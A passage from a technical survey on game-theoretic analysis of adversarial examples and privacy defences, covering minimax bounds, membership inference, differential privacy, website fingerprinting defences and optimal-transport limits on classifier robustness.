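The defender's best reply is the classifier with the lowest loss on $z$. The defender cannot compute this loss, because doing so requires the true labels and the defender receives only the inputs.

One such defence, DENT, adjusts some of its network's parameters on each batch to make the predictions more confident. On CIFAR-10, it appeared to improve on adversarial training by more than 20 percentage points when tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on fixed classifiers. Chen, Wu and colleagues designed an attack that searches for a single batch that fools several classifiers DENT might produce from similar batches. Against this attack, DENT's advantage fell to less than 3 points.

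A defender still has one real way to move second, which is to draw random numbers after the attacker has submitted the batch. When Chen, Wu and colleagues repeated adversarial training on each new batch with fresh randomness, the network became significantly more robust against every attack they tried.

### Attacks prepared without access to the target

The attacker has to move first when they cannot examine or query the target. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, studied an attacker who knows only what kind of classifier the target is and has data similar to its training set. The attacker trains a generator $g$, a neural network that takes an image $x$, its label $y$ and a random number $z$, and produces an altered image within the permitted limit. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of classifiers that might be the target. The attacker aims for

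$$\max_g \min_{h \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(g(x, y, z)),\, y)\big].$$

The minimum is taken over $\mathcal{F}$ because the attacker does not know which classifier in it is the target. The target could be the one with the lowest loss on the altered images, so the attacker can guarantee only that loss. The attacker trains the generator and a stand-in classifier from $\mathcal{F}$ against each other, each improving in response to the other, and then uses the generator on the real target.

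The less the attacker knows about the target, the larger $\mathcal{F}$ has to be. A minimum over a larger set is never higher, so knowing less can never raise the loss the attacker can guarantee. Bose and colleagues illustrated this with two classes of points arranged as interlocking crescents. The best attack against classifiers with a straight boundary moved all the points of a class in the same direction. The best attack against more flexible classifiers pushed the corners of the crescents together and guaranteed a lower loss.

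For some classes, the order makes no difference. Bose and colleagues proved that the minimum and maximum can change places if the loss is convex, the attacker can use any generator within the limit, and averaging two classifiers in $\mathcal{F}$ always gives another classifier in $\mathcal{F}$. Linear classifiers meet the last condition. Suppose they have weights $w$, the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, and the attacker may change each feature by at most $\epsilon$. With the usual logistic loss, the best attack is

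$$g^*(x, y) = x - y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w^*),$$

where $w^*$ are the weights of the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss. If none of these weights is zero, the attack and the classifier are best responses to each other, and neither side would gain from moving second. Neural networks of a fixed design do not meet the averaging condition, so the proof does not cover them.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, the method fooled ResNet-18, a common network design, in 87.0 per cent of attempts when the attacker knew the design but not the training data. The best rival method reached 84.0 per cent. The method also raised the error of a ResNet-18 trained on adversarial examples made with several other networks from 16.8 to 52.2 per cent. Neither result is the loss the attacker can guarantee, because these targets had not trained on the generator's images, and a defender that had might do much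 better.

### Three points and two classifiers

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give an example that can be solved by hand. All inputs lie on a line. Half belong to class $-1$ and sit at 0. The other half belong to class $+1$, with equal shares at $-1$ and $+1$. The attacker may move each point by at most 1. The defender has two classifiers,

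$$f_1(x) = -x - \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_2(x) = x - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where a positive result means class $+1$ and a negative result means class $-1$. So $f_1$ answers $+1$ only to the left of $-1/2$, and $f_2$ only to the right of $1/2$. Without an attack, each misses one of the two groups in class $+1$ and has an error of $1/4$.

Suppose the defender commits to $f_1$. The attacker moves the points at 0 to $-1$, where $f_1$ outputs $+1$, and the points of class $+1$ to 0, where $f_1$ outputs $-1$. Every output is now wrong, so the adversarial risk is 1. The mirror-image attack gives $f_2$ a risk of 1 as well.

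Now suppose the defender tosses a fair coin for each input, after the attacker has moved it, to decide which classifier to use. The attacker can still move class $+1$ to 0, where both classifiers are wrong, which adds $1/2$ to the risk. But the classifiers never both output $+1$, so at least one is right about class $-1$ wherever the attacker moves those points. Class $-1$ therefore adds at most $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{4}$. The adversarial risk of the mixture is $3/4$.

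If the attacker commits first to moving the points at 0 to $+1$, the defender can reply with $f_1$, which classifies those points correctly and gets only class $+1$ wrong, so its risk is $1/2$. An attacker who must move first does better by sending half of the points at 0 each way, which gives both classifiers a risk of $3/4$.

The table gives the risk for each combination. In every attack, the points of class $+1$ move to 0.

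| Defence | No attack | 0 moves to $-1$ | 0 moves to $+1$ | Half of 0 moves each way | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| $f_2$ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Even mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Always answer $-1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The duality gap depends on whether the two sides may randomise. If the defender must commit to one classifier and the attacker must send all the points at 0 to the same place, the minimax value is 1 and the maximin value is $1/2$. Letting the attacker split the points raises the maximin value to $3/4$. Letting the defender mix the classifiers lowers the minimax value to $3/4$ and closes the gap. Meunier and colleagues proved that such mixing closes the gap under broad conditions. Splitting the points helps the attacker only when the attacker moves first, because against a classifier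 it can already see, it can do as well by sending each point to a single best destination.

In the last row, the defender may use any classifier. Always answering $-1$ is wrong for exactly half the inputs, whatever the attacker does. The attacker can force a risk of $1/2$ by moving every point to 0. All inputs then look the same and the labels are evenly divided, so every classifier is wrong half the time. The minimax and maximin values are therefore both $1/2$.

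So $3/4$ is the lowest risk the defender can guarantee with $f_1$ and $f_2$, but other classifiers can guarantee a lower one. The bound also depends on how far the attacker can move points. If the attacker can move them by at most 0.4, a classifier that outputs $-1$ between $-1/2$ and $1/2$, and $+1$ elsewhere, makes no mistakes.

### Bounds from above and below

Usually there are far too many defences and attacks to put in a table. But one defence $u_0$ and one attack $v_0$ are enough to put limits on both values:

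$$\min_u f(u, v_0) \;\le\; \max_v \min_u f(u, v) \;\le\; \min_u \max_v f(u, v) \;\le\; \max_v f(u_0, v).$$

The right end is the loss from the best attack on $u_0$. It is an upper bound on the minimax value, because the defender can guarantee a loss no higher than this by using $u_0$. The left end is the loss of the best defence against $v_0$. It is a lower bound, because the attacker can use $v_0$ whatever the defence. The attack $v_0$ may be a distribution of altered inputs, such as the one that moves half of the points at 0 in each direction.

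If the two ends are equal, all four numbers are equal. This proves that no defence can guarantee a lower loss than $u_0$, without any need to examine the others. For the three spam filters, the proof uses only five of the nine losses: the three in filter C's row and the other two in the column for disguise. The highest loss in the row and the lowest in the column are both 15. In the three-point example, the even mixture gives an upper bound of $3/4$ and the attack that splits the points gives a lower bound of $3/4$, so no other mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$ can guarantee a lower loss.

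The loss in a static test, $f(u_0, v_0)$, gives neither bound. Classifier $f_1$ has a risk of $1/2$ when the attacker is committed to moving 0 to $+1$, but a worst-case risk of 1. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests a defence on images altered in advance using a different network, so it claims robustness only against attacks of that kind and leaves robustness to attackers who know the defence as an open challenge.

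In practice, testers may report an upper bound that is too low because they missed the best attack on $u_0$, or a lower bound that is too high because they missed the best defence against $v_0$.

A bound also covers only the attacks and defences used to compute it. Hamm and Mehra trained a defence to minimise worst-case loss against attacks that use the classifier's gradients. The defence was less robust against attacks from a neural network trained to produce adversarial examples.

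When there is a duality gap, upper and lower bounds of this kind cannot meet. Even when the gap is zero, alternating best responses may not find the pair that would prove it. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo give the example $f(w, z) = wz$, where $w$ and $z$ each range from $-1$ to $1$. One player chooses $w$ to minimize the product and the other chooses $z$ to maximize it. The value is 0 whichever player moves first, and at $w = z = 0$ neither player can gain by moving. But if $z$ starts at 1, the best replies are $w = -1$, then $z = -1$, then $w = 1$, then $z = 1$ again, and the cycle repeats forever.

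An analysis can also easily reverse the order of moves by accident. *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (2026) computes the safety margin a defender can guarantee when the attacker sees the defence and responds. The method divides the possible attacks into regions but requires a single defence against all of them, because finding the best defence for each region separately would treat the defender as if it had seen the attack before choosing.

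The firm without filter C could make this mistake by picking the best filter for each kind of spam: A for plain spam, B for padding and A for disguise, with losses of 2, 5 and 40 per cent. The highest of these is 40, but the firm has to choose one filter before the spammers reply, so the lowest loss it can guarantee is 45 per cent.

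## Privacy defences chosen with the best attack in mind

Some designers of privacy defences search for the best defence by training it and an attacking neural network against each other. Others choose a problem simple enough that a formula gives the best attack, so they only have to search for the best defence.

### Training a classifier against its attacker

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, took the first approach to membership inference. Their attacker cannot see the model's parameters. The attacker submits a record $x$ with known label $y$, and the classifier $g$ returns a probability for each class. The attack $h$ turns $x$, $y$ and $g(x)$ into a probability that the record was in the training set. Its gain is

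$$A(g, h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{members}}\big[\log h\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{non-members}}\big[\log(1 - h)\big],$$

which is highest when $h$ is near 1 for members and near 0 for everyone else. The defender looks for the classifier that solves

$$\min_g \Big( L(g) + \lambda \max_h A(g, h) \Big),$$

where $L(g)$ is the ordinary training loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight on privacy. Without $L(g)$, the defender could simply give every input the same answer, which would be private but useless.

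Training alternates between the two networks. It first updates the attack network several times to better distinguish training records from records in a separate reference set, using equal numbers of each in every update. It then updates the classifier once on fresh training records to lower its ordinary loss plus $\lambda \log h$, which pushes it to classify those records correctly while making them look like non-members.

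Let $p$ be the distribution of the classifier's predictions on members and $p'$ the distribution on non-members. If the attack $h$ can be any function of the prediction, the best attack is $h^* = p/(p + p')$. Its gain is lowest when $p = p'$, because the attacker can then only guess.

The table gives the results as percentages, without and with the defence. Purchase100 contains shopping records, Texas100 hospital records and CIFAR-100 small photographs.

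| Data and network | Test accuracy | Attack network's score | Accuracy of a simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 80.1 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 51.6 | 60 → 58 |
| Texas100 | 51.9 → 47.5 | 63.0 → 51.0 | 65 → 54 |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 44.7 → 43.6 | 53.2 → 50.7 | 77 → 61 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 70.6 → 67.6 | 54.5 → 51.0 | 65 → 56 |

The defence lowers test accuracy by 1 to 4 points and requires a reference set that the classifier cannot train on. On Purchase100, shrinking that set from 20,000 to 1,000 records raised the attack network's score from 51.6 to 59.2.

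Nasr and colleagues score the attack by the average probability it gives to the right answer, so an attack can score near 50 and still be more accurate than guessing. If it gave every member a 55 per cent probability of being a member, and every non-member 45 per cent, it would score only 55, but an attacker who picked the likelier answer would be right every time.

The simple rule in the last column is to guess "member" whenever the classifier gets the record right. If members and non-members are equally common, the rule's accuracy is the average of the classifier's accuracy on training data and its error on test data. On Purchase100, the defended classifier was right on 92.2 per cent of training records and wrong on 23.5 per cent of test records, so the rule's accuracy is 58 per cent. On that dataset, the defence lowered the attack network's score by 16 points but the rule's accuracy by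 only 2.

The rule uses only information that the attack network also had. On the undefended AlexNet, the rule is right 77 per cent of the time, while the attack network scored 53.2. Cautious probabilities explain only part of this difference, because the best cautious use of the same evidence would score 68. The network can therefore fall well short of the inner maximum, so its low scores against the defended classifiers do not show that those classifiers resist better attacks.

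Even a perfect attack of this kind would miss some evidence, because the argument is based on comparing predictions across the whole population. Suppose a classifier would be 60 per cent confident about an unusual record if it had trained on that record, and 20 per cent confident otherwise. If many ordinary non-members also get 60 per cent, that figure alone does not show that the record was in the training data. An attacker who has trained similar classifiers with and without the record, however, can infer from the figure that it was.

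### Stronger attacks on empirical privacy defences

In LiRA, a leading membership inference attack, the attacker trains many models, some with the target record and some without, fits a bell curve to the scores from each group, and checks which curve better explains the real model's score. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) adapted LiRA to five defences whose evidence of privacy comes from experiments, as it does for most practical uses of min-max training.

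Aerni and colleagues also added records that mimic the most vulnerable ones in the data set, and measured the attack on those alone. Tests usually average an attack's success over the whole data set, which can hide a complete loss of privacy for a few people. The paper illustrates this with a deliberately absurd defence that reveals whether one particular person was in the data and nothing about anyone else. This defence passes the usual tests, and scores better as the number of people in the data set grows.

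All five defences kept at least 88 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under the new test, they leaked about ten times as much as the earlier evaluations had suggested, and their ranking changed completely. At similar accuracy, all of them leaked more than well-tuned DP-SGD, the standard way to train a model with differential privacy. This did not show up in the original evaluations because none of them compared its defence with a DP-SGD model above 80 per cent accuracy.

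### What differential privacy guarantees and costs

In its general form, differential privacy allows a small extra probability $\delta$ on top of the factor $e^{\epsilon}$. A mechanism $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of outputs $W$,

$$P(M(D) \in W) \le e^{\epsilon} P(M(D') \in W) + \delta.$$

If a person is equally likely to be in or out of the data, and this does not depend on who else is in it, it follows that no attacker can guess their membership correctly with probability above

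$$\frac{e^{\epsilon} + \delta}{e^{\epsilon} + 1}.$$

The limit holds for every record and for attackers with unlimited computing power, so the defender does not need to train an attack or solve a game. With $\delta$ close to 0, the limit is 73 per cent for $\epsilon = 1$ and 99.97 per cent for $\epsilon = 8$.

DP-SGD achieves such guarantees by limiting each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise, which reduces accuracy. As of 2024, according to Aerni and colleagues, no known technique combined even $\epsilon \le 8$ with high accuracy on CIFAR-10 when all the training data had to stay private. Pre-training on public data helps where such data exist. The DP-SGD model that beat the five defences used so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless, so the evidence for its advantage is also experimental.

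Like the Bayes error, this limit applies to one mechanism and does not show whether another mechanism could leak less for the same loss of accuracy.

### Adding the attacker's beliefs and preferences

Zhang, Venkatesaramani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-Nash Generative Privacy Protection Against Membership Inference Attacks*, searched for such mechanisms for published statistics. A medical study may publish the share of participants who carry each of thousands of genetic variants. An attacker who has someone's genome can compare it with these shares to infer whether that person took part, which may reveal an illness. Before publishing the shares, the defender adds noise that a neural network generates from the list of participants and some random numbers.

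The attacker has a prior belief about who took part and a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that expresses how much false claims matter. Correctly naming a participant gains $1 - \gamma$, and wrongly naming someone else costs $\gamma$. If the published shares make it likely with probability $q$ that a person took part, the expected gain from naming them is

$$q(1 - \gamma) - (1 - q)\gamma = q - \gamma.$$

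The attacker therefore names everyone whose $q$ exceeds $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the attacker names only people more than 90 per cent likely to have taken part.

Attackers with different preferences thus need the same probabilities and differ only in the threshold they apply, so Zhang and colleagues don't need to know $\gamma$. They train the noise generator against a network that estimates the probabilities and is scored by its log loss. The lowest log loss any attacker can reach is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the attacker remains after seeing the published shares. The defender wants to keep this uncertainty high while adding little noise.

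If the defender can use any random mechanism and the attacker any estimate, the order of moves makes no difference under the usual technical conditions, because the expected log score is linear in the defender's probabilities and concave in the attacker's estimates. An equilibrium is then a true minimax solution for log loss, but log loss can rank defences differently from the share of correct guesses.

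Two hypothetical mechanisms each protect a person who is equally likely to be in or out of the data. The first reveals the truth 10 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise, which leaves 0.90 bits of uncertainty. The second always gives a hint that is right 60 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.97 bits. The second is better by entropy, but the attacker guesses correctly 60 per cent of the time against it and only 55 per cent against the first. An attacker with $\gamma = 0.9$ would prefer the first because it sometimes gives certainty.

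Zhang and colleagues proved that an attacker with a fixed but mistaken prior cannot achieve a lower expected log loss than one with the true prior. A defender who plans for the true prior is therefore also safe against attackers with a mistaken one. But an attacker with accurate side information, such as a list of a clinic's patients, can do better than the defender planned for.

In practice, the attacker in training is again a finite network. Zhang and colleagues proved that its error shrinks as the network grows, at a rate that depends on the effective dimension of the attacker's probabilities. That dimension can be as high as the number of people, which was 800 in most of the genetic experiments. With 800 dimensions, making the network ten times wider would lower the bound on its error by only 0.6 per cent. The theorem therefore doesn't give a usable limit on what a stronger attacker could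 learn.

The experiments compared the new defence with differential privacy on 5,000 variants per person, with the same loss of usefulness. The attacker's AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing, was 0.53 against the new defence and 0.91 against differential privacy. But the defender needed accuracy for only 10 per cent of the variants, so the new defence could add noise to the rest without reducing usefulness. Differential privacy did not make this distinction, and matched the loss of usefulness only at $\epsilon = 125{,}000$, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. The comparison shows the value of adding noise where the defender does not need accuracy, but it does not test differential privacy at a meaningful setting.

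An earlier paper, *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Privacy-Utility Tradeoff in Sharing Genomic Summary Statistics* (Zhang, Venkatesaramani and colleagues, 2024), shows the risk of planning for the wrong attacker. It describes a defence optimised against an attacker who does not know that noise has been added, so the defence works only while the noise stays secret.

### One website disguising its page sizes

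Neither side needs a neural network if the attacker sees only one number. *Self-Defense* (Athanasiou, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2024) considers a website administrator who wants to hide visits to their site among visits to similar sites. The attacker sees the size of one encrypted page and knows how often every site, including the defended one, produces each size. The administrator can pad pages to make them larger but can't shrink them or change any other site.

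Let $C_t$ be the distribution of page sizes on another site $t$, and $q$ the distribution the administrator chooses. The attacker wants to know only whether the visit was to the defended site. The administrator does not know the attacker's prior beliefs and has to plan for the worst ones, which divide the probability evenly between the defended site and the site most different from it. The best attacker is then right with probability

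$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\max_t \mathrm{TV}(q, C_t),$$

where TV is the total variation distance. The best $q$ is the one whose largest distance to any other site is as small as possible.

Suppose there are two other sites, one with pages of exactly 10 kilobytes and the other exactly 20. If the defended site copies the first, an attacker can always tell it from the second. If it uses each size half the time, it is at a distance of 1/2 from both, so the attacker is right at most 75 per cent of the time.

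With many sites and sizes, the best $q$ can be found by linear programming, which minimises a sum under linear constraints. One constraint is that pages cannot shrink. Athanasiou and colleagues tested the method on a Romanian news site and 19 similar sites. Under the worst prior beliefs, a trained classifier was right 89 per cent of the time without a defence and 78 per cent with the best $q$. The formula also gives 78 per cent as the maximum, so no classifier can do better from the page size alone.

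Rounding every page's size up to a multiple of 5 kilobytes, a common kind of padding, raised the attacker's accuracy to 95 per cent. The other sites did not round their page sizes, so the attacker could recognise the defended site by its multiples of 5 kilobytes.

This is an exact minimax guarantee, but only against an attacker who sees a single page size. Someone watching a Tor connection also sees the timing and direction of thousands of packets. The linear program also doesn't penalise extra bytes, though the administrator could limit the average page size by adding another linear constraint.

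### Adaptive Tamaraw

Defences for whole page loads have a poor record. *Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 re-evaluation by Mathews and colleagues, in which most of nine prominent defences failed against adaptive attacks. *Lightening the Load* (Khajavi and Wang, 2025) lists the strongest published attack on each of several defences. These attacks identify the page 96.6 per cent of the time against WTF-PAD, 95.9 per cent against FRONT, 81.5 per cent against Surakav, which imitates realistic traffic, and 25.3 per cent against Tamaraw.

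Tamaraw has a high overhead because it uses the same packet rates for every page. Khajavi and Wang introduced Adaptive Tamaraw, which uses different rates for different groups of pages. In advance, the designer sorts recorded page loads into traffic patterns and puts similar patterns into groups, each with at least $k$ patterns from several pages. Every new page load starts at a common rate. Once a classifier assigns the load to a group, the defence switches to that group's rates, which have a lower overhead. All loads in a group switch at the same moment, so an attacker learns only the group from the time of the switch.

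The calculation assumes an attacker who knows the defence completely and can tell which group a load belongs to. Within a group, the only remaining difference is the total length, which the defence rounds up to a multiple of $L$ packets. The best attacker therefore guesses the most common page among loads of that group and length. If $n_{\ell,w}$ is the number of loads of page $w$ with length $\ell$ in a group of $n$ loads, the attacker's success rate for that group is

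$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell} \max_w n_{\ell,w}.$$

If ten page loads look identical to the attacker and the most common page accounts for four of them, the attacker can be right at most 40 per cent of the time. Averaging this limit over all the groups of identical-looking loads gives the bound on the attacker's overall accuracy.

For $k = 7$ and $L = 100$, the average bound was about 45 per cent. The defence added 144 per cent to traffic and 74 per cent to loading times, compared with 158 and 83 per cent for ordinary Tamaraw. The largest reduction came with $k = 2$ and $L = 1{,}000$, where extra traffic fell from 258 to 223 per cent and extra loading time from 199 to 135 per cent. Khajavi and Wang add these two reductions together and report a total of 99 percentage points. Bounds below 30 per cent require larger groups, which reduce the overhead less.

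In four tests with retrained attacks, the bounds ranged from 35 to 43 per cent, and the best attack came within 2 to 5 points of each. Together, the bound and the attack therefore locate the inner maximum quite precisely. But the calculation relies on the groups working as planned. In a test, the classifier chose the right group for 81 per cent of loads, no group for 10 per cent and the wrong group for 9 per cent.

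The guarantee is an average, so some pages may be much more exposed than others. It also applies only to this defence. Khajavi and Wang built the groups one pattern at a time, always adding the pattern that kept the attacker's average success lowest, and chose the rates from a fixed list. This search can miss better defences, so the result is an upper bound on the minimax value.

### The least leakage for a given cost

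NetShaper, a 2024 system, gives network traffic a differential-privacy guarantee instead. Liu and colleagues point out that its privacy parameters add up over repeated use, and that it does not establish how low leakage could go for a given overhead. In July 2026 they published a bound on this minimum leakage for a simplified model of traffic.

Let $X$ be the site and $P_x$ the distribution of some traffic feature, such as the delay between packets, when a user visits site $x$. The defence replaces $P_x$ with $Q_x$, and $Y$ is what the attacker then observes. The least possible leakage at cost $D$ is

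$$R(D) = \min_{Q}\; I(X; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_x P(x)\, W_1(Q_x, P_x) \le D.$$

The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is how many bits an observation removes from the attacker's uncertainty about the site. It covers every attacker who sees only this feature, so the inner maximum is exact. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability the defence has to move and how far. Leakage falls as the budget grows, but each equal increase in the budget reduces it by less. For two equally likely sites, removing all leakage requires a budget of at least half the Wasserstein distance between their original distributions.

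In the earlier example, two pages load quickly 80 and 30 per cent of the time, and one observation leaks 0.19 bits without a defence. Changing a load from quick to slow, or from slow to quick, counts as a distance of 1. Delaying page 1 so that only half its loads are quick gives an average distance of 0.15 and cuts the leakage to 0.0303 bits. The minimum leakage at that distance is 0.0290 bits, which requires 60 per cent quick loads for page 1 and 40 per cent for page 2. A defence that only delays packets can't achieve this, because page 2 would have to load faster than it does now. The model counts speeding traffic up the same as slowing it down, so its minimum may be unachievable, and $D$ is not a number of extra bytes or seconds.

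Liu and colleagues measured how much information three defences leaked through the delays between packets, using the five pairs of sites that were easiest to tell apart by these delays. FRONT leaked 0.028 bits more than the minimum for its overhead, WTF-PAD 0.034 bits more, and TrafficSliver, which splits traffic over several routes, 0.124 bits more.

The minimum is exact only for memoryless defences, which treat each packet independently. The model also draws a new site for every observation, whereas all the packets in a real page load come from the same page, so weak evidence from each packet adds up, as it does over many posts from one social media account. FRONT and WTF-PAD come within a few hundredths of a bit of the minimum, yet attacks that use whole page loads identify the page more than 95 per cent of the time against either defence.

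## The lowest possible error on adversarial examples

Researchers can calculate the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier could have. They need only the data and the limit on the attacker's changes, so they don't have to train a classifier or run an attack.

### Inputs that an attacker can make identical

Suppose an attacker can alter an image of a 3 and an image of a 7 into the same picture. A classifier gives that picture one label, so it gets at least one of the two digits wrong. If we pair up such inputs, using each input at most once, every classifier makes at least one error per pair.

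Suppose six inputs lie on a line, with negative ones at 0, 4 and 10 and positive ones at 2, 8 and 12. Without an attacker, a classifier can get all six right. If an attacker can move each input by at most 1, a negative and a positive input conflict when they are at most 2 apart, because the attacker can move both to the same point. The input at 2 then conflicts with those at 0 and 4, and the input at 10 conflicts with those at 8 and 12.

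Pairing 0 with 2 and 8 with 10 leaves 4 and 12, which are too far apart to pair. Each pair forces at least one error, so any classifier makes at least two errors on the six inputs, an adversarial risk of at least 1/3. A classifier that answers "negative" below 6 and "positive" above it makes exactly two errors, on the inputs at 2 and 10, so 1/3 is the lowest possible risk.

With two classes, the best pairing gives the exact minimum. Every conflict joins a negative input to a positive one, so the conflicts form a bipartite graph. By the König-Egerváry theorem, the largest number of separate pairs in such a graph equals the smallest number of inputs whose removal leaves no conflicts. In the example, removing 2 and 10 is enough. A classifier can get the removed inputs wrong and still correctly label everything within reach of each remaining input, because no two remaining inputs of opposite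 classes can be moved to the same point.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, extended this argument from lists of inputs to probability distributions. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the distributions of two equally common classes, and let the attacker move each input by a distance of at most $\epsilon$. A coupling $\pi$ assigns all the probability in $p_0$ to partners in $p_1$. It costs 1 to pair inputs that the attacker cannot bring together and nothing to pair inputs that it can. The lowest average cost is an optimal-transport cost:

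$$D_\epsilon(p_0, p_1) = \min_{\pi} \; P_{(x, x') \sim \pi}\big(d(x, x') > 2\epsilon\big).$$

If $R_\epsilon(g)$ is the adversarial risk of a classifier $g$, the theorem states that

$$\min_g R_\epsilon(g) = \frac{1}{2}\big[1 - D_\epsilon(p_0, p_1)\big].$$

For the six inputs, the best coupling matches 0 with 2, 10 with 8 and 4 with 12. Only the last pair contributes to $D_\epsilon$, so $D_\epsilon = 1/3$ and the minimum risk is again 1/3.

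The minimum is taken over all classifiers, so it is also a lower bound for any smaller class, such as neural networks of a certain size. When $\epsilon = 0$, only identical inputs conflict, so $D_0$ is the total variation distance and the formula gives the ordinary Bayes error. When $D_\epsilon = 0$, the attacker can pair every input with one from the other class and move both to the same point. No classifier can then do better than a coin toss, as in the three-point example of Meunier and colleagues.

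### Two overlapping bell curves

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof of the theorem and solved several cases exactly. In the simplest, the inputs are single numbers, and the two classes follow normal distributions with means $\mu_0 < \mu_1$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. While $\epsilon$ is less than half the distance between the means, the lowest adversarial risk is

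$$R_\epsilon^* = Q\left(\frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_0)/2 - \epsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$.

Suppose the means are $-1$ and $+1$, the standard deviation is 1 and the budget is 0.5. The attacker then raises the lowest possible error from $Q(1)$, or 15.9 per cent, to $Q(0.5)$, or 30.9 per cent.

One defence and one attack are enough to confirm this. Suppose the defender answers "positive" above 0 and "negative" below it. The attacker can push a positive input across the boundary if it is below 0.5, and a negative input if it is above $-0.5$. These inputs make up 30.9 per cent of each class, so the defender can guarantee an error of at most 30.9 per cent. The attacker can guarantee an error of at least 30.9 per cent by moving every input 0.5 towards the other class. The means are then $-0.5$ and $+0.5$, and even the best classifier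 for the altered data is wrong 30.9 per cent of the time.

A defender may have seen only one attack, which moves the positive class down by 0.5 and leaves the negative class alone. The means under this attack are $-1$ and $+0.5$, so the best boundary is halfway between them, at $-0.25$. The defender expects an error of 22.7 per cent. But an attacker who responds to this boundary will also move the negative class up. The classifier then misclassifies 40.1 per cent of negative inputs and 22.7 per cent of positive ones, an average of 31.4 per cent.

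| Boundary | No attack (%) | Only positive class moves (%) | Both classes move (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9 | 23.4 | 30.9 |
| −0.25 | 16.6 | 22.7 | 31.4 |

Moving the boundary to $-0.25$ lowers the error against the known attack by 0.7 points and raises the worst-case error by 0.5 points. The move therefore does little harm here, but the defender's forecast of the error is almost 9 points too low.

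The forecast would be right if the attacker could move only the positive class. For example, a spammer can rewrite spam but not other people's ordinary mail. In that case, the best boundary is $-0.25$ and the minimax value is 22.7 per cent.

At a budget of 1 or more, the attacker can make the two classes look exactly alike, so the lowest possible risk is 50 per cent. A defender can achieve this by always giving the same answer. At a budget of 1.5, keeping the boundary in the middle, at 0, would raise the risk to 69.1 per cent. The best defence therefore changes abruptly as the budget passes 1, from using that boundary to ignoring the input.

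With several features, the best classifier can change more gradually. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that a linear classifier is best for two normal distributions with the same covariance, but its weights may depend on the attacker's budget. Suppose one feature has class means of $\pm 1$ and 25 weaker ones have class means of $\pm 0.2$, all independent and with standard deviation 1. The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.2, which is enough to remove the difference between the classes in every weak feature.

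| Classifier | No attack (%) | Best attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker: uses all 26 features | 7.9 | 28.6 |
| Best with an attacker: uses the strong feature only | 15.9 | 21.2 |

The weak features are useful evidence as long as nobody tampers with them, so a defender who ignores them loses 8 points of ordinary accuracy to reduce the worst-case error by about 7 points.

### An equilibrium without randomness

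In the example with two bell curves, the boundary at 0 and the attack that moves both classes are best responses to each other. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved that such a pair exists for any two input distributions when each input is a fixed-length list of real numbers.

Their defender chooses the region $A$ in which the classifier answers "positive". Their attacker chooses altered distributions $p_0'$ and $p_1'$, which it must be able to produce without moving any input by more than $\epsilon$. For equally common classes, the error is

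$$r(A, p_0', p_1') = \tfrac{1}{2}\, p_0'(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, p_1'(A^c),$$

where $A^c$ is the region in which the classifier answers "negative". The theorem states that

$$\max_{p_0', p_1'} \min_A \; r(A, p_0', p_1') = \min_A \max_{p_0', p_1'} \; r(A, p_0', p_1'),$$

and that some region and some pair of altered distributions achieve this value. The duality gap is therefore zero, and the game has a Nash equilibrium in which the defender uses a single classifier.

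On the left side, the attacker has already committed to $p_0'$ and $p_1'$, so the defender faces an ordinary classification problem whose lowest error is the Bayes error, $\frac{1}{2}[1 - \mathrm{TV}(p_0', p_1')]$. The attacker therefore makes the two distributions overlap as much as possible. It does this by pairing points according to the best coupling of the original data and moving both partners to their midpoint whenever they are at most $2\epsilon$ apart.

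This does not contradict Meunier and colleagues' example, in which the defender gained by mixing two classifiers. That defender had only those two to choose from, whereas Pydi and Jog's defender can use any region.

Whether a Nash equilibrium exists also depends on the threat model. Pydi and Jog contrast their result with earlier work in which no equilibrium exists. In that work, the attacker could move inputs any distance but was penalised for moving them, instead of having a fixed limit on how far each input could move.

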